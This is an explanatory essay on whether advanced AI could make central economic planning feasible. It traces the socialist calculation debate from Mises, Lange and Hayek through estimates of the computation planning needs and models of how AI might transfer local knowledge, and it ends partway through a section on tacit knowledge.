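# Does Advanced AI Make Central Economic Planning Easier or Harder?

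## What is central planning, and why was it said to fail?

In a centrally planned economy, a single authority, usually the state, decides what to produce, with which resources and for whom, instead of leaving these decisions to market exchange. Since 1920, economists have argued over whether such an authority could allocate resources rationally, a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate. The collapse of the Soviet Union discredited planning for a generation. Artificial intelligence has revived the debate, which reached the opinion pages of the *Financial Times* in August 2026.

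In a column, Martin Sandbu, the *Financial Times*'s European economics commentator, observed that nearly everyone expects AI to intensify capitalism, for better or worse. INDEP, a network that promotes democratic economic planning, published an extract in its notice *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). Sandbu suggested that if AI fulfils even some of its promises, it could instead serve the planned economy that many dreamt of in the twentieth century but that was never realistic then. He imagined an AI with access to the record of every transaction that could predict who wants what, and who can produce it at what cost, better than market prices could. Such an AI "would surely bury Hayek", he wrote, referring to Friedrich Hayek, whose essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is probably the best-known argument against planning.

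Others had raised the question before him, including the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who holds that AI offers the first real alternative to market signals. The AI company Thinking Machines took the opposite view. In a July 2026 statement that the economics blogger DBx (2026) reproduced with approval, it cited Hayek and argued that planning fails, however intelligent the planner, because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and private.

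Streetwise Professor's blog post *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a reply to Sandbu, calls him an idiot and argues that once an AI hands out goods itself, it cannot learn from the prices of the transactions it has replaced. The economist Saifedean Ammous, in another reply, republished by the Property and Freedom Society (2026), thought Sandbu had addressed the wrong problem. In his view, planning fails because it lacks property rights, and Hayek's talk of knowledge only confuses people. Valentin Boboc, in *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning?*, written for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, objected that markets create the data a planner would need. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), from the Dutch pension investor APG, also disagreed, arguing that no AI can see the future.

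These critics agree that Sandbu is wrong, but they give at least three different reasons, and one critic dismisses another's. This disagreement dates back to the start of the debate.

AI in late 2026 can build entire websites, review contracts and solve mathematical problems that had stumped researchers for decades. Sandbu had in mind stronger AI that could do most or all of the thinking work that people do, at low cost and in many copies. We can call this advanced AI.

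### What counts as central planning

Central planning, as Hayek defined it, directs the whole economic system by one unified plan. Under competition, many separate people make their own plans, as a baker does for tomorrow's dough or a household for its shopping, and adjust them to one another. Since people plan under both systems, Hayek argued that the dispute over economic planning is about who should do it.

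Industrial policy is not central planning by this definition. A government that subsidises chip factories, or publishes investment targets and presses banks to meet them, steers resources towards favoured industries, but firms still buy and sell at market prices. France's postwar "indicative planning" was industrial policy despite its name. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in the IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), treats it as part of a coordinated capitalism that helped Western Europe catch up after the war but became a hindrance once growth depended on invention.

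Regulation is even further from central planning. A rule against lead in paint restricts a paint maker, who still decides how much paint to produce and what to charge. Opponents of regulation have long used Hayek's critique, as Acemoglu remarks, but an argument against running a whole economy from one office does not automatically apply to a rule about one ingredient.

Large firms are the hardest case. Managers inside a company allocate staff and materials by instruction, and some companies are bigger than some countries' economies. But a company buys inputs, hires workers and sells products in markets, so its internal plan depends on market prices. The same is true of a nationalised enterprise in a market economy.

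### Mises on capital goods

The debate began in Vienna after the First World War. *AI and Economic Calculation*, a post by the economist Lynne Kiesling on Knowledge Problem, traces it to Otto Neurath, who argued that the war had shown a government could plan a complex economy and that money would become unnecessary. Ludwig von Mises replied in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920).

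In the commonwealth Mises imagined, people receive coupons for consumer goods and may trade the goods, even for money. If they swap one cigar for five cigarettes, the authority learns how they value the two. Mises also allowed that the authority might know exactly which goods people need most urgently. The problem he saw was with capital goods (the machines, steel and buildings that people use to make other things). Because the community owns all of them, nobody sells them, and so they have no prices.

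*The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), a sympathetic history, reduces the argument to three steps. Without private property in the means of production, there is no market for them. Without that market, they have no prices that reflect how scarce each of them is. Without those prices, nobody can tell the projects that are worth their cost from the far larger number that are only technically possible.

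Mises's example was a railroad. A new line would make some transport cheaper, but building it would use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. To find out whether the saving exceeds the cost, someone has to express all these things in a common unit. In a market economy, money prices supply that unit, and the price of iron or coal reflects its value in other uses. A socialist authority has only quantities such as tonnes of iron and hours of labour, which can't be added together. Mises wrote that it could still order the line built, but it would be relying on "vague estimates".

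Mises considered two solutions. One was to calculate in hours of labour, as many Marxists proposed. Suppose product P takes eight hours of work and two units of a raw material, product Q takes nine hours and one unit, and each unit of the material takes an hour to obtain. Both products then require ten hours of labour, so they count as equal, although P uses twice as much of a scarce material. Labour also varies in quality, and Mises saw no way to convert an hour of skilled labour into hours of simple labour except by looking at what buyers pay for the results.

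The other proposed solution was for state enterprises to work like the divisions of a big company, which keep separate accounts and charge one another for supplies. Mises answered that those accounts work only because the company can base its prices on outside markets. When a state coal syndicate "sells" to a state iron syndicate, the price is arbitrary if neither owns anything, and if they own their mines and mills, the system is no longer socialist.

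He conceded that a planned economy would need calculation only because conditions change. If nothing ever changed, it could go on repeating whatever arrangement it had inherited from the market.

### Lange and Lerner's planning board

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, answered this criticism in the 1930s, and Abba Lerner developed similar ideas. They agreed that a rational economy needs prices for capital goods, but argued that it could get them without private owners because a planning board could set them.

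Jacek Kochanowicz describes Lange's scheme in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises. Consumers buy what they like in ordinary shops. The state owns the enterprises, and their managers follow two rules: produce in the cheapest way, and expand output until the cost of one more unit equals its price. The Central Planning Board sets the prices of all inputs, but it does not have to know the right ones in advance. If it sets steel at 100 a tonne and factories ask for twelve million tonnes while the mills offer ten, it raises the price. Some factories then cut their orders and some mills produce more. If a shortage remains, the board raises it again; if stocks pile up, it lowers the price. Lange took the procedure from the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, who had described competitive markets as groping towards equilibrium in the same way. Lange later noted that the argument assumed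 the process would reach equilibrium.

Lange claimed his system would have two advantages over a real market. With no income from capital, the state could distribute earnings more equally, and investment would follow a long-run plan instead of short-lived opinions about the future. He was confident enough to propose a statue of Mises for the hall of the future planning board, to thank him for pointing out the problem.

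Nobody ever ran a national economy in this way, but Streetwise Professor says today's electricity markets come close. In parts of the United States, an operator collects offers from power suppliers and bids from buyers for each location, sometimes for every five minutes, and uses an optimisation program to work out who should generate. The resemblance is limited because the offers and bids come from market participants with money at stake.

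Hayek raised that difference as one of his objections to Lange. As Kochanowicz summarises it, Hayek asked why managers would follow the rules and what would stop them from cheating. To check them, the state would need a large number of controllers, who would have to work out for each plant whether another combination of inputs would have been cheaper.

### Hayek on scattered knowledge

By 1945 Hayek had a more general argument. No single mind ever has all the relevant facts about resources, techniques and wants, he wrote, because they exist as incomplete and often contradictory bits of knowledge scattered among different people. If one mind did have them all, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic, which economists had already solved on paper.

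Much of this knowledge is not scientific. Hayek called it knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, such as knowing of a machine that stands idle half the week, a surplus stock that could be used during an interruption in supply, or empty space on tramp steamers that a shipper can make a living by filling. Such facts soon go out of date. Statistics also leave them out, because statisticians have to group together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters. Later writers call the whole difficulty the knowledge problem.

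The people on the spot must therefore make the decisions, but they know little about the wider economy. Hayek used the market for tin to explain how prices make up for this. Whether a source of tin closes or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, buyers compete for the available tin and its price rises. We can add some trades to Hayek's outline. A food canner who can pack in glass at almost the same cost switches to it, while a solder maker with no good substitute pays more and carries on. The canner's switch raises the price of glass, so other glass buyers use less of it. The higher price of tin also makes poorer deposits worth working. Each person needs to know only one price and their own business, so tens of thousands of people end up using less tin even though perhaps only a handful know why.

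To get the same result by giving orders, a planning office would have to find out what every user of tin would lose by having a tonne less, and what each could use instead. It would then need the same information about the users of glass.

Lange's board can set off the same chain of substitutions by raising the posted price when the tin warehouses empty. Lange and Hayek therefore disagree about less than it first appears. Hayek agreed that even an all-knowing planner would need an index of value for each scarce resource. He doubted that a board could keep these values accurate for goods that differ by grade, place and day, when it sees only totals and the people who know better have no particular reason to act on what they know.

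### Five separate obstacles

Opinion on who won the debate has swung back and forth. The American economist Robert Heilbroner recalled that Lange seemed to have won decisively in the 1930s, but in 1990 he declared that Mises had been right. Boettke and colleagues, who report Heilbroner's view, also cite Duncan Foley, who thinks the whole debate misses the point because the choice between socialism and capitalism concerns the social relations in which people produce. They agree with Don Lavoie, a historian of the debate, that the original participants talked past each other. One cause is that "planning cannot work" can mean several things. An invention that overcomes one difficulty with planning may therefore leave others unsolved.

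Even planners who had every fact would still have to compute a good allocation among millions of products. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked that even with computers, they would need 30,000 years to draw up one complete and balanced plan for the coming year. Lange regarded computation as the main obstacle and thought that technology had removed it. In a late essay he wrote that his answer to Hayek would now be "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. Planners did try to use computers. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts Victor Glushkov's 1962 proposal to the Soviet authorities for a national computer network. Another attempt was Chile's control room of the early 1970s.

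Collecting the facts is a different task, which Hayek wrote about in 1945. The knowledge exists, but it is spread among individuals, in what they know or can do. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it fully into words. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model what happens if AI can write such knowledge down.

Planners cannot collect some facts because those facts do not exist yet. APG gives the example of the iPhone, which consumers were not asking for in 2006. The demand became visible only after Apple had taken the risk of supplying it. Boboc makes the broader claim that preferences and prices emerge only as people trade. Hayek developed this idea in his later work on competition as a discovery procedure.

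Managers may also give the planner false information, even about facts they know and could easily report, if the truth would hurt them. Badly chosen rules make this worse. Yuri Maltsev, a former economist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, describes in his foreword to Mises how Soviet planners set an enterprise's profit as a percentage of its costs, so a manager who spent more earned more. Ammous's complaint about property is partly about the same problem, because an official who loses nothing from a bad investment has less reason to check the figures carefully.

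Finally, someone has to decide what the plan should achieve. Mises noted that a waterworks may spoil a beautiful waterfall, and that a calculation in money cannot settle whether to build it. In a market economy, people make many such choices separately, each with their own money, and leave the rest to politics. A planner has to make nearly all of them for everybody. An AI could advise, but people have so far had to tell every AI system which outcomes matter, a point Knowledge Problem takes from the management scholar Stephen Phelan.

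Writers on AI often treat the problems of central planning as one. The abstract of *Max*, a thought experiment by the legal scholar Edward Parson, attributes the failure of past planning mainly to human planners' inability to manage data gathering, analysis, computation and control. AI may well affect each of these differently. A faster computer would shorten the computation but wouldn't stop a manager from lying. Sensors in every warehouse might detect the lie, but they wouldn't show whether anyone would want a product that doesn't exist yet.

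### Control and performance

The "control" in Parson's list is different from performance. Control is the state's ability to enforce its economic decisions, whether or not they are good ones. Performance is how well the planned economy meets people's wants compared with a market economy. A state might order every bakery to deliver a fixed tonnage of bread at a fixed low price, and send inspectors to make sure they all comply. There will still be queues if people want more bread at that price than the quota provides, or if the plan has sent the flour to a town that half its workers have left. The state then has complete control over the bakeries, but the economy performs poorly. Better inspectors, whether human or artificial, would improve control but might not shorten the queues.

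Mises and Hayek wrote almost entirely about how well central planning would perform. Mises assumed that people would obey a socialist authority's orders about a railroad.

Soviet history has many cases of the state setting prices at which it could not supply enough goods. *Prices in the Politburo, 1927*, by Mark Harrison, records that the Politburo met in January 1927 to discuss progress on an existing policy of cutting the retail prices of industrial goods. A government can lower a posted price by decree, but that does not ensure that shops have goods to sell at the new price. By Maltsev's account, the Soviet state eventually set 22 million prices, 460,000 wage rates and more than 90 million work quotas. Around 1990, according to official statistics he cites, 234 of the 277 basic consumer goods in the state's "market basket" were missing from its distribution system. These figures describe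 a state that was still setting prices for goods it could not supply, but Maltsev was a fierce opponent of the system and was describing its last, disordered years, so they are a poor guide to how it performed in calmer decades.

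## Can computers now solve the planning problem?

Suppose a planner already has complete, correct and up-to-date information and only needs to compute the plan. Fedorenko joked that this would take 30,000 years, while Lange thought a computer could do it in less than a second. Their estimates differ by a factor of about a trillion, and more recent ones differ by even more, mainly because they are for different problems. Finding a consistent plan takes far less computation than finding the best one, and deciding how much soap to produce takes far less than deciding who gets each bar.

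### Making a plan add up

Industry uses up part of what it produces. Imagine an economy with only two goods. Each tonne of steel uses up 0.1 tonnes of steel, in worn-out tools, and 0.2 tonnes of grain, which the steelworkers eat. Each tonne of grain uses up 0.3 tonnes of steel and 0.1 tonnes of grain, as seed. Households want another 15 tonnes of steel and 10 tonnes of grain for themselves, which economists call final demand. Total output has to cover both uses:

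steel = 0.1 × steel + 0.3 × grain + 15

grain = 0.2 × steel + 0.1 × grain + 10

The answer is 22 tonnes of steel and 16 of grain. The steelworks then use 2.2 tonnes of steel and the farms 4.8, which leaves the 15 that households want. The steelworkers eat 4.4 tonnes of grain and the farmers sow 1.6, which leaves 10.

The economist Wassily Leontief wrote this for any number of goods as x = Ax + d. Here x is the list of total outputs, d is final demand, and A is a table in which each column lists the inputs needed to make one unit of one good.

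A computer can solve the equations exactly or work in rounds. To work in rounds, it starts with final demand, 15 and 10, and adds the inputs needed to make those amounts, which raises the totals to 19.5 and 14. These larger amounts need more inputs, so the next totals are 21.15 and 15.3. After five rounds they are 21.97 and 15.97. The method works only if the economy produces more than it uses up. If a tonne of steel took more than a tonne of steel to make, the totals would grow for ever. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), which simulates a contest between a planner and markets, states this condition as a "spectral radius" below one. The spectral radius is roughly the number by which each round multiplies the remaining error. It is about 0.35 in the steel and grain economy, so each round removes about two-thirds of the error.

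### Finding the best plan

Leontief's equation leaves the planner nothing to choose, because it takes final demand as given and allows only one recipe for each good. Suppose instead that a planner has 100 units of labour and 150 of fuel, and can make bread or cloth. A unit of bread takes one unit of labour and two of fuel. A unit of cloth takes one of each. The planner values a unit of bread at 3 and a unit of cloth at 2. If b and c are the amounts of bread and cloth, the problem is:

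maximise 3b + 2c

with b + c at most 100 (labour)

and 2b + c at most 150 (fuel)

If the planner makes only bread, the fuel runs out at 75 units, worth 225. If the planner makes only cloth, the labour runs out at 100 units, worth 200. The best plan is 50 units of each, worth 250, which uses up all the labour and all the fuel.

Mathematicians call this linear programming because the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. Fernández Salguero credits the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich with showing that production planning could take this form, and that the solution includes an accounting price for each scarce resource. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), George Dantzig invented the simplex method for solving such problems while working for the US Air Force.

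Economists now usually call those accounting prices shadow prices. With one more unit of labour, the best plan becomes 49 units of bread and 52 of cloth, worth 251. With one more unit of fuel instead, it becomes 51 units of bread and 49 of cloth, also worth 251. An extra unit of either resource adds 1 to the value of the plan, so each has a shadow price of 1.

Now suppose an engineer proposes making soap. A unit of soap takes one unit of labour and three of fuel, and the planner values it at 3.5. The inputs are worth 4 at their shadow prices, so the planner should reject the proposal. Nobody has bought or sold any labour or fuel, yet the planner has compared the value of the inputs with the value of the soap in a common unit. Mises had argued in 1920 that only a market for capital goods could supply such a unit. Kantorovich's method shows that a calculation can also supply one if the planner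 knows all the recipes and stocks.

The prices depend on how the planner values the final goods. If the planner raises the value of cloth from 2 to 3, the shadow price of labour rises to 3 and that of fuel falls to zero, because the best plans no longer run short of fuel. The inputs for the soap are now worth only 3, so the planner should make it after all. Consumers could settle the values by what they buy, as Lange proposed, but otherwise somebody has to choose them.

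Kantorovich avoided choosing values by fixing the proportions of the final goods, for example three nappies for every towel, and then producing as many complete sets as possible. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, an essay on Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) objects that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the proportions. He doubts that anyone could form real preferences over millions of goods. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would still have to fill in the details, and each detail favours some people's wants over others'.

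### Engelhardt's 10.5 quintillion years

The most pessimistic estimate comes from the economist Engelhardt (2013), who considered how to distribute 80,000 kinds of consumer goods among six billion people with different tastes. This problem has 480 trillion unknown quantities, one for each pairing of a good with a person, and so 480 trillion equations. He concluded that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, working together, would take at least 10.5 quintillion years to solve it.

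His figure fits the standard textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, in which the work grows with the cube of the number of equations, so twice as many take eight times as long. For 480 trillion equations, the method takes about 7 × 10^43 steps. In 2013 the 500 machines could together do roughly 220 quadrillion steps a second, so they would have needed almost exactly 10.5 quintillion years.

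Faster general methods exist, but they would not make this calculation practical. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI found a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, compared with n^3 for the textbook method. A month later it proved that no method built from ordinary arithmetic steps can do better (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*). The same method speeds up solving equations. Even if we ignore its overheads, which are likely to be enormous, Engelhardt's calculation would take about 150 million years.

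A planner can do much better by solving a smaller problem. Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, objected that Engelhardt had posed an imaginary problem, whose size is the number of goods times the number of consumers, and had then greatly overstated its difficulty. In Lange's scheme, people spend their incomes in ordinary shops, so the planner has to decide how many shirts to make but not who gets them. That leaves 80,000 equations, which a machine that does a quadrillion steps a second could solve in about a third of a second, even by the textbook method.

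Cwik and Engelhardt (2023) replied with a new estimate in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*. According to the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, they now put the problem at more than three quintillion equations, which would take a machine doing a quintillion steps a second about 108,529 years. The textbook method would take the same machine more than 10^29 years, so the new estimate must assume a method with far fewer steps. The estimate is still large because the problem is now over 6,000 times bigger, presumably because it still counts each good separately for each person. Cwik and Engelhardt also consider using more supercomputers, but calculate that powering them would take enough wind turbines to cover the oceans. They reject limiting the number of goods as tyranny. These objections don't apply to a planner who lets people choose what to buy.

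Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had argued since the early 1990s that computers could handle detailed planning in physical units because most goods need few direct inputs. A bakery uses flour, yeast and ovens, but not ship propellers. Almost every entry in Leontief's table A is therefore zero, and the computer can skip the zeros.

Suppose an economy has ten million goods, each with 100 direct inputs. The full table has 100 trillion entries, but only a billion are nonzero, so one round of the method described above takes about a billion multiplications. Tens of rounds should be enough, and an ordinary computer could finish them in about a minute, though collecting the data for the billion entries would take much longer.

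*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) proposes supplying people with basic goods outside the market and tests the idea on invented data. The largest runs had 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. Each good needed up to 2,000 others, and the number of inputs affected the speed most. A desktop computer solved every case in under 20 seconds. Samothrakis assigned people to 200 typical patterns of consumption instead of planning for each person, and suggested recalculating the plan every night.

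Lange was roughly right about this version of the problem. If planners know what final goods they want and each good has one recipe, a computer can balance production across a whole economy.

### Shalizi's thousand years

Choosing the best plan takes more work because we do not know in advance which resources will run short. In the bread and cloth example, we can compare three plans. With thousands of resources and millions of goods, there are far too many combinations to compare one by one, so a computer has to find the best plan without checking them all.

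Shalizi assumed the planners had complete information and asked how long this search would take. He used the economist Alec Nove's estimate that the Soviet Union in 1983 had 12 million distinct products, down to specific types of ball bearing. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes on a desktop computer. Shalizi generously assumed this would soon take one second.

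But a winter coat in Smolensk doesn't help someone who needs one in Moscow, so a plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. Otherwise it leaves out transport. With only 1,000 locations, 12 million products become 12 billion. The best upper bound Shalizi had on the running time grows roughly with the number of variables to the power 3.5. By that bound, a thousand times as many variables take about 30 billion times as long, so a one-second calculation would take about a thousand years.

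He then considered ways to reduce the computation. Accepting a slightly worse plan saves very little time, because these methods get from a rough answer to a precise one quickly. Another idea, which the economists in *Red Plenty* favour, is to compute only the shadow prices and let firms trade at them. As far as anyone knew, computing those prices was as hard as computing the whole plan.

Dividing the economy into separate problems would save a huge amount of time if the parts were independent, but they are linked, if only because they all need labour. Planners could ignore some of these links and give each part to its own computer. Shalizi remarks that each computer would then be much like a firm, and that the mismatches between their plans would be much like the "anarchy of the market" that socialists had wanted to abolish. He also cites a result by the economist Rob Axtell that a market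 in which people trade in pairs can get close to a set of equilibrium prices with far less computation than any known central method, though the outcome depends on who happens to trade with whom first.

Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years is probably too pessimistic, because he based his starting time on practical performance and his growth rate on the worst case. If we apply the worst-case formula to the original 12 million variables, a machine doing ten billion steps a second would need at least about 20 million years, whereas the desktop computer needed a few minutes. Real problems are much easier than the formula implies, partly because their tables are also mostly zeros. Shalizi acknowledged that the formula was only an upper limit, but the special structure he considered was an economy that splits into separate parts. An economy's table can be mostly zeros even if the economy doesn't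 split this way.

Computers have also become faster. A machine that does a quintillion steps a second is very roughly ten million times as fast as a desktop from 2012. Even if solving time grows at Shalizi's rate, and starts from a few minutes instead of one second, this machine would need about a week to solve a problem with his 12 billion variables. That assumes the work divides evenly among its processors, which is hard to arrange for linear programming. If the plan must also distinguish dates, giving a million versions of each product instead of a thousand, the work grows by another factor of about 30 billion and the same machine would need hundreds of millions of years. Whether a detailed optimal plan is feasible therefore depends on how far real problems stay below the worst case at sizes nobody has tried.

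### A new algorithm for linear programming

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes it as one of several results. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Huiberts calls the existence of such an algorithm one of the two big open questions in her field.

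Mathematicians call a method polynomial if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Linear programming already had such methods, but the guaranteed limit on their number of steps grew with the number of digits in the data. If a planner measured a bakery's use of flour as 0.30182 instead of 0.3, each multiplication would take longer, and the method might also need more of them. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a limit on arithmetic steps that depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

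This result settles an important theoretical question, but it may not help planners much. Planning takes a lot of computation mainly because there are so many goods, places and dates. The number of digits matters less, since nobody knows a factory's needs to twenty decimal places. The new guarantee still allows the computation to grow quickly with the number of goods, places and dates. An algorithm whose computation grew with the tenth power of the number of variables would meet the guarantee but be useless for planning.

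A guarantee of speed can matter little in practice. The simplex method is still among the most widely used tools for supply-chain decisions, and Huiberts told Quanta Magazine that "nobody's seen it not be fast". Yet on the same day in November, OpenAI also proved that the textbook version must sometimes take more than a polynomial number of steps. Huiberts reports that the number of variables in the proof's smallest problem has about ten quintillion digits. She adds that real programs don't follow the textbook version and rely on tricks such as slightly altering the limits. Planners might gain more from an AI that improves those tricks, or finds a shortcut in one particular plan, than from a better guarantee for every possible problem.

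### Factories that are cheaper when they are bigger

Linear programming assumes that the ten-thousandth shirt takes the same inputs as the first. Similar methods still work if later shirts take more inputs, but not if production has increasing returns, where the cost per unit falls as output grows.

Shalizi's example is a regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk. The aircraft needs a crew and a minimum amount of fuel however few passengers it carries. Plans with one flight a day or none may both be workable, but no plan can use half an aircraft. Steel mills and software also have large fixed costs. Mathematicians call such problems non-convex, meaning that a mixture of two workable plans may not be workable.

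In an ordinary linear program, the computer can find the best plan by making small improvements until none is left. With fixed costs, it can get stuck on a worse one. If a region has no steel mill, spending slightly more on one produces no steel, even if a whole mill would be well worth building. The computer has to treat each possible mill as a yes-or-no choice, and 50 possible mills give more than a quadrillion combinations. Samothrakis let each good's recipe vary with the amount produced, but his method is sure to find the best answer only if the problem stays convex.

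Shadow prices also become less useful for large projects, such as a steel mill or Mises's railroad. A shadow price gives the value of one more unit, so a planner can use it to judge a few extra tonnes of coal with confidence. But a large project may change the prices used to judge it. To judge a railroad properly, the planner would have to compute the best plan with it and the best plan without it.

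AI has recently changed what mathematicians know about hard problems of this kind. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. So some hard problems are less hard than researchers had believed, though nobody has found a polynomial method for them. Earlier that month OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) explains that this means that, for many optimisation problems, it is hard to guarantee an approximate answer even slightly better than the one a standard technique gives.

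These results concern the worst cases, which planners may not meet. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, a notoriously hard type of problem. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units. By June researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a difference of less than 0.01 per cent. Proving that his route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years of work by a single computer. A transport ministry could have used the route from March 2003 without waiting for that proof.

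Planners would also be satisfied with a very good set of steel mills, even if it wasn't the best. An economy is far larger than a tour of Sweden and its parts interact in more ways, so planners might not get as close to the best answer, or know how close they were. But firms in a market have the same difficulty. Shalizi points out that increasing returns undermine the theorems about market efficiency and tend to produce monopolies, so a planner who falls short of the best plan may still do no worse than a market.

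## Can AI give planners the knowledge that people hold locally?

All those calculations start from a complete table of recipes, stocks and wants. Hayek thought no planner could fill in such a table, because the information is scattered among millions of people, many of whom could not write down what they know. The economist Boettke applies this argument to AI in *The Wisdom of the Market*. He writes that nobody can turn a shopkeeper's understanding of customers' habits into a data point and feed it to a model.

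Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, economists at Stanford and Harvard, make the most careful opposing case. They agree that scattered knowledge used to favour local decisions, but argue that AI can turn much of it into something an organisation can copy and send anywhere, and can process far more of it in one place than a human office could. They therefore expect central control to become more feasible and more efficient.

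### Who should own the ovens?

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. In a café chain, for example, each café has assets such as a shop and ovens. Before trading begins, everyone puts in effort that pays off inside this business. A manager learns what the neighbourhood likes to eat, while headquarters might improve the ordering system. No contract can specify such effort, since nobody could prove in court that a manager had failed to understand her neighbourhood. People therefore make the effort only if they expect a share of the gains, and their share depends on who owns the assets. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed this approach to firms in the 1980s.

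The parties divide the profit by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party receives the average amount that its joining adds to the value of the business, across all the orders in which the parties could join one at a time. In half of these orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone. In a sixth, she joins when only headquarters is there, and in the remaining third, she joins last.

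The outcome depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which the value of a manager's effort rises when headquarters controls both cafés' assets instead of only hers. The other, α, is the fraction of that effort's value she can achieve without headquarters. If α is 0.3, her effort is worth 30 per cent as much alone as it is with headquarters.

If headquarters owns everything, a manager on her own has no ovens and earns nothing, but in one order out of six her effort is worth λ times as much. If she owns her café, she loses the λ but can earn α in half of the orders. When she joins last, ownership makes no difference. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to make an effort if:

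λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the assets, so above this threshold everyone invests more under central ownership and the business earns more. When α is 0.3, the threshold is 1.9, so joint control would have to almost double the value of a manager's effort to reach it.

To represent Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig now suppose that each café's ovens are useless without its manager's local knowledge, which she cannot pass on. Headquarters then gains nothing from controlling the other café's ovens unless that café's manager is there too, so λ no longer affects the comparison. Headquarters has the same incentive whoever owns the ovens, but each manager tries harder if she owns hers, because her effort then also raises what she could earn alone. Local ownership is therefore better, however large the coordination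 gain might otherwise have been.

If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can hold it together with the ovens, and the threshold of 1 + 3α applies again. But headquarters may have the knowledge and still be unable to process it all. With N cafés, of which it can process only K, central ownership wins if:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are ten cafés and α is still 0.3. If headquarters can track only two, λ has to exceed about 6.8. The threshold falls to about 2.7 if it can track five, and to about 1.4 if it can track all ten. The threshold is high when headquarters can track only a few cafés because only those cafés gain from coordination, while all ten managers lose the incentive of ownership. The number of cafés matters much less than the fraction headquarters can track. With a million cafés and the capacity to track half of them, the threshold would be about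 2.6.

These conditions are sufficient, but not necessary, for central ownership to be better. Central ownership may also be better below the threshold, for example if headquarters' efforts are worth far more than the managers'. A threshold of 6.8 therefore does not mean that a chain with an overstretched head office should sell its cafés to their managers.

### From the model to the economy

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use examples, rather than their model, to argue that AI makes knowledge transferable and raises K. AI can read old paper records and learn skills from recordings of people at work. It also finds patterns nobody knew about, such as signs of fraud in payments. They think Walmart's analysts can now learn from its till records what a local shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive, such as which customer always buys peppermint ice cream. To support the claim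 that AI raises K, they note that AI models in 2025 could take in up to a couple of thousand pages at once and look up further facts when needed.

Hayek objected that statistics group separate details together, and he concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot" (quoted in Econlib 2010). The till records answer this objection well, because a computer can keep every sale separate. Boettke is right that a single data point could not hold what the shopkeeper knows, but several years of receipts might hold a good deal of it.

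Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede several limits to their argument. Writing in 2025, they thought people were still better at dexterous work such as folding laundry, and at reading faces and voices. AI can fail in rare situations for which it has little data, and it predicts unusual tastes poorly. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover has to act for itself. Contracts between AI systems could not cover every event, so several systems might each need the right to decide when something unexpected happens. Laws on privacy, competition or professional licences may prevent central control where it would otherwise be worthwhile, and people may simply want a human judge or therapist. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent periods.

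Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, but they have become slightly more cautious. In their September 2025 draft, they wrote that powerful AI "shifts" the best place for control. In the abstract of the published chapter, they write "can shift" instead.

The model is also limited as a guide to planning because ownership affects only how hard people prepare. Once everyone has made their effort and agreed to cooperate, the business earns the same whoever owns it. Hayek's question of who should use less tin when it becomes scarce is not analysed separately but included in λ, and the model assumes that a headquarters with the right knowledge would answer it well. The model also has no figures for λ or α in any real industry, so it can show that AI pushes towards centralisation if AI makes knowledge transferable, but not how far.

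### Polanyi's driver

Whether AI makes knowledge transferable is partly a question about tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we know more than we can tell". He thought, for example, that no amount of teaching about how cars work could replace a driver's skill. Breaking the skill into parts does not help much either, because people perform worse when they concentrate on each movement.

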